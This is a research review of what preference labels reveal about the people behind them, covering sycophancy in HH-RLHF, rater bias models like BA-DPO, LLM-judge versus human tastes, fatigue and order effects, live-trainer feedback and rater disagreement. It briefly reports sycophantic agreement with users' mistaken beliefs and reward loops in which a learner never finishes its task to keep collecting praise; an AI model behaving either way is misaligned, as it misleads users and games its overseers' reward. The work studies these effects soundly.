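An assistant is sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a source of this behaviour in preference labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and asked GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They used logistic regression to predict the labels from these features and estimate the effect of each one with the others held fixed.

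The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

Including truthfulness in the regression makes the result more convincing, because users are often right and an answer that agrees with them may win for being correct. But GPT-4 judged both features. If it missed some errors, or sometimes mistook politeness for agreement, the estimate for agreement would partly reflect those mistakes. Even if the effect were six points, the maximum, a rule of thumb suggests that an observer would need about 640 pairs that differ in agreement to reach odds of 100 to 1 against a source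 with no preference for agreement.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares people with reward models and LLM judges on pairs of answers constructed to differ in a single feature. The reward models' preferences for sycophantic answers differed substantially from people's, and LLM judges favoured such answers more than people did. A strong preference for agreement may therefore be a sign of an LLM judge. A judge can show this preference without having opinions of its own, because it can read the user's opinion in the prompt and reward an answer for repeating it.

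### A shared taste or real quality?

Better regressions can narrow the gap between a taste and a judgment of quality, but the labels alone cannot close it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this for a simple model of biased raters. They give each rater k a number b_k for how much that rater favours a chosen attribute, such as being long. Let g(A) be 1 if answer A has the attribute and 0 if it does not. Then

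P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + b_k × (g(A) − g(B))))).

Suppose length adds nothing to quality, and two raters favour long answers by 0.5 and 1.5 points. Or suppose length adds one point of quality, and the raters' biases are −0.5 and 0.5. In both cases a long answer leads by 0.5 points with the first rater and 1.5 with the second, so any given set of labels has the same probability in either case. If the raters have judged enough of the same pairs, the labels are sufficient to infer that their biases differ by one point, but not to infer the average bias.

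A learner's behaviour can absorb the raters' average bias, which looks just like quality because it depends only on the prompt and the answer. Because the learner isn't told who gave each label, it cannot absorb the differences between raters, so its behaviour loses the part of the bias that would reveal distinct raters.

BA-DPO modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. It estimates the bias terms during training and by default treats the raters' shared taste as bias, so the model shows the attribute about as often as it did before training. Ferrara and colleagues describe this as a normative choice that cannot be settled from the labels. A developer who thinks long answers are better could choose differently.

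The first experiment with BA-DPO used 60 simulated raters who favoured answers signed with certain names. Before training, the models signed with a woman's name about half the time. Ordinary DPO raised this share to 96% or more, while BA-DPO held it between 49% and 55%. Across two models and two attributes of the names, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift. Its estimates of individual raters' biases correlated with the true values at 0.95 or above. The test favoured BA-DPO because the simulated labels followed the formula it assumes.

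The second experiment used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 real people. When one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, raters preferred it about 73% of the time. DPO lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens and a larger model's by 68, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so nobody knows how much of the increase should have been removed. Ferrara and colleagues therefore checked whether the learner predicted labels better on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. The gap was 9 to 13 percentage points under DPO and no more than 5 under BA-DPO.

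Formatted answers won almost as often as long ones in MultiPref, but DPO hardly changed how often the models used formatting. The strength of a preference in the labels therefore does not reliably predict how strongly it will show in the trained model.

### The same tastes in LLM judges

LLM judges also have these preferences, so they can distinguish people from LLM judges only if the two have them to different degrees. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reviews research in which LLM judges favoured longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers with a particular sentiment or an appearance of authority.

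LLM judges may have acquired some of these preferences from people, since developers often train language models on human preferences before using them as judges. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) examined how training changes a model's judgments by testing two families of open models at successive stages, from the base model through training on example answers to training on ranked pairs. At each stage, the model compared 200 pairs of short stories written by models from the other family. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each story, averaged over both display orders.

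The training made the judges more sensitive to length and display order. It barely changed their preference for predictable stories, with an estimated increase of less than one percentage point for every trained judge. The data did, however, allow for an increase of about five points on the most unequal pairs. The study covers only small models and ten story prompts, and it does not trace the preference for length to human labels in particular. Developers also train models on preferences generated by other models. If an LLM judge has learned some of its preferences from people, the reward based on its judgments could reflect human preferences even if no person has rated the outputs of the model being trained.

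People and LLM judges may share a preference but differ in its strength. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two people and five LLM judges compared the same 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had a version formatted in markdown (headers, bullets and bold text) and a plainer one. The two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and four of the five LLM judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The 57% excludes a third volunteer, who chose "Response 1" for every pair.

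If these rates held generally, someone looking at human labels would need about 70 formatting comparisons to reach odds of 100 to 1 that they didn't come from the mildest of the four judges, and about six for the most extreme. However, the human rate is based on only 60 choices, so its margin of error is wide. The data are also compatible with a true human rate of 69%, in which case reaching the same odds for the mildest judge would take more than 700 comparisons. Human rates also vary between groups, and LMArena's voters like formatting much more than these two people did.

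LLM judges have also shown stronger tastes than people in other comparisons:

- In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an LLM judge chose stories by reasoning models, which work through a task before they answer, in 59 of 60 pairs. People chose them 55.2% of the time, and individuals varied widely.
- In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), removing the effect of length from an LLM judge's choices raised the correlation between its model rankings and LMArena's from 0.94 to 0.98. LMArena's voters like length too, so the judge's taste for it was probably stronger than theirs.

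A combination of preferences should identify the source of a judgment more reliably than any single preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measures how far reward models' preferences depart from people's on each feature. The mismatch was only about 15% for structured formatting but more than 50% for vagueness and for jargon. A source that favours lists about as much as people do but favours jargon far more would therefore resemble a reward model, and later detectors of machine judgments rely on differences of this kind. The same mismatch makes it harder for a learner to recognise people by the strength of their preferences, because the reward model distorts those strengths before the learner receives its reward.

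Developers can also reduce the differences between LLM judges and people. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* argues that anyone who wants LLM judges to match people should correct the judges' biases relative to human preferences, which would mean keeping the biases that people have. To the extent that the correction worked, the judge would share human tastes at the same strength. Other tastes may be harder to share. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on people's votes, which controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. A person may mark down a slow answer, but an LLM judge that receives two finished texts isn't affected by how long either took to load.

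### Mathematics, code and games

Nearly all these tastes were found in conversation, advice and creative writing. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because correctness might outweigh other preferences in the labels, so their findings may not apply to a system trained only on mathematics. People and LLM judges can also agree much more on technical material. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about software code, a panel of people and a panel of language models agreed on 88.2% of comparisons between systems. The gap between the two panels' scores correlated only weakly with answer length (0.18), which accounts for about 3% of the gap's variation.

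Some of these preferences cannot arise in a game, since a game screen has no tone of voice and no opinion to agree with. Raters can still favour a style of play, as the Enduro raters did by rewarding any progress. But rewarding progress is also a sensible way to define the task, so a learner with information only about the game would have no basis for attributing it to the raters' taste.

Correct mathematical proofs can vary more in style, from terse to fully explained. A learner that could check its own proofs might find that two valid ones earned different rewards and infer that something besides validity affects the reward. But the difference could come from a person who likes clear explanations, an LLM judge or a programmed bonus for length.

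## Fatigue, order and delay

Some traces of human raters appear only in the sequence of their labels, unlike a preference for long answers, which shows up in any order. Raters may take less care as they tire, give the same answer several times in a row, react to the item they have just seen, speed up with practice, and stop for the night or the weekend. Developers usually shuffle labels before training a reward model, so the order reaches a learner only when people reward it in real time.

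### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) examines a labelling project that recorded the time of every label. Three university students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, they worked separately through seven batches of 500 tweets, whenever they chose.

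The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random labelling and 1 is perfect. With five possible labels, two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. The steepest fall, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Most disagreements were over whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

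The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was consistent for two of the three students, and Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But runs also depend on how common each label is. If labels follow one another independently, the average run is

1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares).

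The finished dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so runs of the same label would average 1.6 even if every student paid attention. In a batch that was 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, they would average 1.85. To show that a student had stopped paying attention, one would have to compare the runs in each batch with those in a shuffled copy of the same labels.

The students also became faster, with the median time between labels falling from about 20 seconds in the training round to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Speed had no visible link to agreement, since the students took about as long over tweets they agreed on as over those they didn't. They sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most steeply after their speed had levelled off.

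When annotators speed up during a session, the cause looks more like practice than carelessness. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, cite earlier crowdsourcing studies in which the time per item dropped quickly and then levelled off, while labels became more reliable towards the end of a session. *Cascading Biases* (2022) looked for shortcuts, such as copying text or working too quickly, among people writing test questions. The number of questions a person had already written had almost no correlation with any of the shortcuts (−0.09 to 0.02).

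### Why agreement was highest within a minute

The strongest pattern in the Setswana data concerns how far apart in time the three students labelled the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet at almost the same time have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. That may partly explain their higher agreement, but the time span between a tweet's labels also grew over the project, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. Tweets with short spans therefore probably came mostly from early batches, and anything else that lowered agreement later would produce the same table. Comparing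 short and long spans within a single batch would help to separate the effect of the time span from that of other changes over the project.

The students may also have worked together. For 901 tweets, nearly two full batches, all three labelled the same tweet within a minute. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, they were then no more than about three to seven tweets apart, which is unlikely if they started at unrelated times. The labelling tool hid each student's labels from the others, but three students at one university could still have sat in the same room and discussed the hard cases. Their agreement of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral is often unclear.

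The project also cannot show that tiredness caused the decline. It had only three raters, who judged sentiment rather than comparing outputs, and they did not re-rate the late tweets after a rest. Agreement was almost unrelated to tweet length or the certainty of the language identification, so harder tweets are a less likely explanation, but still a possible one. Abdulmumin and colleagues also point to the university calendar. The fifth batch coincided with end-of-quarter tests and deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with end-of-semester preparation.

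Someone with the timestamps could therefore see weeks of interrupted work that fit an academic term. This is better evidence of human raters than a slightly longer run of "neutral" ratings. The timestamps could also show gaps at night and on weekends.

### Drift within a session and between sessions

A fall in agreement between raters may not show which of them has changed. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats to check each rater against their own earlier judgments. Two of the researchers judged whether 1,000 uses of "rather than" in research papers annoyed them. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers.

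The first reader gave the same answer to 61 of 80 repeated items, and the second to 67. Most changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure", and few were to or from "annoying". The share of items the first reader found annoying was flat after the first fifth. The second reader found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they read on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch.

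On a later set of items, the two readers' rates of answering "annoying" changed in opposite directions. For papers from 2026, the first reader's rate rose from 11.5% to 17.9%, while the second's fell from 8.3% to 5.0%. The first reader reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, which is a different process from fatigue. The evidence suggests that a rater's standards may shift more between sessions than during them. However, it comes from two people who were studying the phrase and expected recent uses to annoy them more. The data are also too sparse to exclude a moderate trend. The second reader's odds of answering "annoying" were an estimated 2.5 times higher at the end than at the start, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

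### The influence of the previous item

A rater's last answer can affect the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for this with a regression:

current label = β0 + β1 × (previous label) + β2 × (correct label) + noise.

If raters respond only to the item in front of them, β1 is zero. A negative value means they tend to alternate. They may expect a "false" after a "true" (the gambler's fallacy), or a good item may make the next one look worse (a contrast effect). A positive value means the last score pulls the next one towards it (anchoring).

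Mathur and colleagues found that workers tended to alternate their answers in two tasks with binary choices. They used a logistic version of the regression, so the coefficients describe changes in odds. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, β1 was −0.169 for those with at least 60% accuracy, which means their odds of answering "true" were about 16% lower after a "true" than after a "false". When workers judged which of two events came first, β1 was −0.567, and the corresponding odds were about 43% lower.

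When workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well translations preserved meaning, their scores moved the other way, drifting slightly towards the previous score. Among good workers, the effect shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence session to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still settling on a scale at the start. The effect was much stronger (0.192 overall) among workers whose scores had failed the quality checks, and it did not shrink with practice.

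Workers scored translations 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. The gap was still 0.12 after averaging scores from 15 workers, because all of them saw the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, which turns the bias into independent noise.

These effects could help an observer who knows the order of the labels. By the rule of thumb for accumulating evidence, the observer would need at least 460 labels for the alternation in the event task to give odds of 100 to 1 against a source whose answers don't depend on the previous one. The alternation in the sentence task is weaker, so the observer would need at least 5,000. An LLM judge that receives each item in a separate request can't be influenced by previous items, but one that reads a whole list at once might be influenced by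 its earlier answers.

Longer trends can be fainter still. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels from 908 people who each judged up to 50 tweets. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". Detecting the decline in "offensive" labels with the same confidence would take roughly 13,000 labels. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause, but every rater of a given batch saw the tweets in the same order, so they could not separate tiredness from the influence of earlier tweets. A rater of Estonian texts described such an influence in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), saying that a text seemed less subjective after several highly subjective ones in a row.

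Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had used the same experiment to compare task layouts. People who checked all their tweets for offensive language first and hate speech second marked 59.0% as offensive, compared with 54.4% among those who did the reverse. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second pass. But when both questions appeared on one screen, people marked only 51.6% as offensive, so the choice of layout changed the labels more than the supposed fatigue did.

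### Thin evidence from preference labels

Researchers have rarely measured the effects of fatigue, order or delay in preference labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that most public evidence of strain among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Preference datasets often include timestamps, but they rarely record breaks, workload or what a rater read earlier in the day.

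Two small studies come closer:

- *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked side-by-side preference labelling over long sessions and reports that quality declined less with its own rating method than with a simple choice between two answers. Each method had only five raters.
- In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases, which could reflect ordinary inconsistency as easily as drift.

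Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters who work under sustained distress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose 20% of labels come from distressed raters, whose chance of choosing the comforting answer rises from 50% to 65%. Raters overall would then choose it 53% of the time, which a Bradley–Terry reward model represents as a lead of 0.12 points for that answer. With a drift penalty of τ = 0.5, training would raise the odds of a comforting answer by about 27%. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has shown that it operates in real preference data.

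If it did, the learner would receive a reward for comfort with no sign of when or why the raters had changed. Someone with the original records could check whether many raters' judgments shifted suddenly after their employer revised the instructions. Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. In another of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same group. Their judgments carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

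### Delayed reward from a live trainer

When a person trains an agent live, each reward arrives at a particular moment, and the learner can relate it to recent actions. Most of the agents in this research have learned a single game or robot task, so they are the closest existing cases to a domain-restricted system with human raters.

The simplest trace is delay. A person who sees a good move takes a fraction of a second to press the button, and by then a fast agent has done something else. Knox and Stone dealt with this in TAMER, which they described in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). TAMER divides each reward among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to be responding to each of them. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, an action that began b seconds before the reward and ended a seconds before it gets a share of

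∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b.

Suppose the trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and the agent acts every 0.2 seconds. If a reward arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit and the three before it get a third each. TAMER learns from these shares to predict the trainer's reward for any action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. In a slow game, the trainer can respond before the next move, so the reward doesn't need to be split.

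A learner without this correction might still find that its reward fits its earlier actions better than its latest one, and that the lag varies. But network traffic or a slow scoring program can also cause a variable lag, and a learner that knows only a game has no data on human reaction times to compare it with.

### A surplus of praise

In *Teachable robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) asked volunteers to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The volunteers gave more positive than negative rewards, even early in training, when the robot was making many mistakes. They also used rewards to encourage actions the robot had not yet taken, for example by rewarding an object they wanted it to pick up next. TAMER's delay formula cannot represent this, because the reward comes before the action.

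Extra praise can cause trouble for a learner that adds up future rewards. Suppose a trainer gives an average of 0.2 points per step, and the learner multiplies each later reward by a further 0.95 for every step it has to wait. Wandering around forever is then worth

0.2 / (1 − 0.95) = 4 points.

If finishing the task earns one point and ends the session, the learner does better by never finishing and repeating a loop of rewarded actions instead. Knox and Stone later called such loops positive circuits. TAMER avoids them by considering only the predicted reward for the next action, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the longer-term consequences.

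Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate signal for guiding the robot, so people no longer had to use rewards for guidance. They also had the robot try to undo its last action after a negative reward.

Mostly positive feedback is weak evidence of a human trainer, since a programmer can easily write a reward that is positive on most steps. Rewards that arrive before the action they concern would be more unusual, but they could also be ordinary rewards for approaching the right object.

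### Praise that depends on progress

People also judge an action against what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), participants trained a virtual dog whose behaviour was improving, steady or getting worse. The final behaviour was the same in each case, but people tended to reward it if the dog had been improving and punish it if the dog had been getting worse.

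Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

advantage = value of this action − average value of the agent's current behaviour.

Suppose an action is worth five points. Its advantage is two when the agent's usual behaviour is worth three, and zero once the usual behaviour is worth five. A trainer whose praise tracks this advantage will therefore praise the action less as the agent improves. An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed reward for each action would then lower its estimate of the action's value. COACH makes an action more likely in proportion to the feedback it receives, so zero feedback leaves the probability of a well-learned action unchanged.

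A game score gives the same reward for the same move in the same position, however much the agent has improved. If that reward fell as the agent improved, the learner could infer that its reward depended on its history, but not that a person was responsible. Programs can also score an agent relative to its recent average, much as Christiano and colleagues did when they rescaled the Atari rewards.

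### What silence means

Live trainers often give no feedback on an action. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, found that some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mostly punish mistakes and ignore correct actions. Silence therefore suggests that the action was wrong if the trainer is of the first kind, and right if the trainer is of the second.

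Their model gives each trainer an error rate and two silence rates: one for actions the trainer thinks are right and one for actions the trainer thinks are wrong. Suppose a trainer stays silent after 10% of the actions they think are right and 80% of those they think are wrong, and misjudges 5% of actions. The probability of silence is then

- after a right action: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.135;
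- after a wrong action: 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765.

A single silence raises the odds that the action was wrong by a factor of 5.7. If silence were equally common after right and wrong actions, it would carry no information.

One version of the algorithm, I-SABL, estimates the silence rates from the trainer's feedback while it learns the task, so they don't have to be specified in advance. It therefore builds a small model of how a particular person praises and punishes, even if it has no other data about people. This is already a human model by Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, and it exists because the designers assumed that the feedback comes from a trainer. A standard reinforcement learner has no such assumption and would treat each silence as a reward of zero.

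## Disagreement between raters

Two raters can disagree because one of them made a mistake, which may not happen again, or because they want different things from an answer, which will keep causing disagreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the usual assumption in RLHF, which is that labels vary randomly around a stable target, so that enough of them average the disagreement away. If raters apply different standards, collecting more labels only gives a more precise measurement of the mixture of standards.

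### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 40% always prefer B. If nobody can link any two labels to the same rater, the data look the same as if a single noisy rater had picked A 60% of the time. In both cases, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Suppose someone can link pairs of labels that one rater gave on equivalent items. In the divided pool, the two labels always match, while the noisy judge's labels match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Seven linked pairs that all match would favour the divided pool by nearly 100 to 1, and a single mismatch would rule it out.

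Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result. They count a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1, and take the average label each rater would give over many repeats. The variance of these averages across raters, written τ, measures persistent disagreement. It satisfies

(chance that two raters disagree) − (chance that one rater disagrees with themselves) = τ / 2.

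Two labels from different raters in the divided pool disagree 48% of the time. Raters never disagree with themselves, so all of that disagreement is persistent. The noisy judge's labels also disagree 48% of the time, but none of that disagreement is persistent. Real raters probably fall in between. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT disagreed with one another on 27.4% of comparisons. If they had contradicted their own earlier answers 15% of the time, the remaining 12.4 points, just under half of the disagreement, would have been persistent.

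Linked repeats still cannot show whether a rater has an opinion. A rater who prefers A 20% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin also picks A 60% of the time, and gives matching answers on 52% of repeats. To detect such non-attitudes, Saravanan and colleagues need an interface that lets raters decline to choose. Their proof also assumes that, apart from the rater's lasting tastes, a second answer is independent of the first. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it would look more stable than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data built to match their theory.

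Persistent disagreement need not be about values, either, since raters may consistently apply different readings of "helpful".

Some models of raters cannot represent differences in taste. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), each rater follows a shared Bradley–Terry model with some probability and otherwise chooses at random. If a rater consistently opposed the majority, the best-fitting value of that probability would be zero, the same as for a rater who always tossed a coin.

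### How a reward model combines different standards

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects labels but is not given to the reward model. A rater's identity is one example. Others could be the day of the week, the instructions the rater was following or a momentary error of judgment. Since the reward model gives each output one score, that score has to combine the effects of all these contexts.

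Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average share of labels it would win against the alternatives. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B averages 70% and A averages 60%, so the reward model ranks B first even though most raters prefer A.

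| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A would win a majority vote against either rival, but B has the highest Borda count. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all three comparisons puts B about 0.31 points above A and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, even though 60% of raters prefer A. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would lead B by 0.41 points. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example for DPO, in which adding an answer that is nobody's favourite reverses the order of the other two.

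Borda count also rewards dishonest labels. If the raters who prefer A claimed to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, with every pair of outputs compared equally often. Real training doesn't meet these assumptions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes as developers collect more labels. The exact ranking therefore depends on which outputs developers choose to compare.

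Comparisons also lose information about how much people care. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, all raters value one answer at 0.5. 90% of them value a second answer at 1, but the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the second answer wins about 56% of comparisons, so training favours it even though its average value is −0.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context. Standard training does recover it in some cases, for example when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output's value.

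### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of possible scores. In its simplest version, the reward model estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each output, and sets

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread makes an output's wins and losses less predictable.

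One test of the method used HH-RLHF, whose raters judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The reward model trained on the combined data had no information about which standard applied. The outputs themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for both together. A version of the method that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. These figures rank the same way, but 0.53 is now the result for the harmlessness data alone. A single such figure therefore cannot show whether a dataset mixes standards.

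The spread can be useful in training. Siththaranjan and colleagues took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The fixed-score version did so 32.1% of the time when they used the average score, and 13.4% when they used a score near the bottom of each answer's range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%.

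The method's labels are not linked to individual raters, so it cannot attribute the spread to different people. It estimates the spread from how decisively an output wins against many others and from an assumed form for the distribution. A wide spread could come from raters who disagree with each other or from one inconsistent rater. In HH-RLHF, some of the spread came from two sets of instructions, which a single rater could have followed on different days.

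### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets that keep each rater's label. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all their preferences were slight or tied. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs met this definition.

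The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to develop a list of causes, then three of them independently classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
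| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences. Factors such as length, technical level or an ambiguous request influenced more than 75% of them. Only 14% to 24% of diverging pairs involved errors. These are errors in the answers, which one rater may have missed or judged less serious, so the percentages do not measure how often raters made mistakes.

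The classification shows that raters had plausible reasons to disagree, but it doesn't show that their disagreements would last. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask raters to judge the same pairs again, so a rater who chose the shorter answer might have chosen the longer one an hour later. Random mistakes alone could also produce about as much disagreement as MultiPref found. Ignoring ties, four raters with identical tastes who each made independent mistakes 12% of the time would split on about 40% of pairs, close to MultiPref's 39%. A better test would be whether the same rater keeps choosing shorter answers across many pairs, which per-rater bias terms like those in BA-DPO can estimate.

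### Reward models and judges on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models often don't give two answers similar scores when raters disagree about which is better. One of their models, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, put the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most raters called a tie. The gap on diverging pairs was 1.22, about halfway between those figures. It was 1.34 on pairs where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

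They also tested whether a small score gap could identify these strongly contested pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 in eight tests. Their own distributional models, which learned from every rater's label and used the strength of preferences, scored 0.58 to 0.65. The text of two answers therefore gives only a weak indication of whether people will disagree about them.

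Someone with labels from several raters could use the pairs on which the raters disagree to distinguish a group of people from a single decisive judge. Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge declared a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the rates were 57.3% and 64.6%.

An LLM judge can be very consistent on questions that divide people. Zhang and colleagues used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses an LLM judge to score answers. For 21 of these prompts, some models complied with the request and others refused. The judge preferred the answer that complied in all 21 cases.

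### Recovering types of rater

If raters disagree because they have different tastes, it may be possible to sort them into types. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one comparison between two answers per rater is not enough to do this, even with unlimited raters. They assume that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights vary between raters. If half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights, every comparison comes out 50–50, just as it would if no rater cared about any of the features.

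Choices among three answers can distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones. Suppose raters choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, with length scores of −1, 0 and 1. Half the raters give length a weight of 2 and the other half −2. Under the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, about 44% of raters choose the short answer, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. Indifferent raters would choose each a third of the time. An observer would need about 37 such choices to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the raters are divided rather than indifferent, but could not tell the two apart with any number of two-way choices.

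The general result also requires that the answers vary enough in their features and that the choice of prompts and answers a rater sees not depend on that rater's tastes. It recovers the mix of tastes behind the labels but doesn't show that each taste belongs to a different person. One rater who strongly preferred long answers half the time and short ones the other half would produce the same three-way choices as a group split evenly between those tastes. With only one choice per rater, nobody can tell whether a rater's taste stays the same from one choice to the next.

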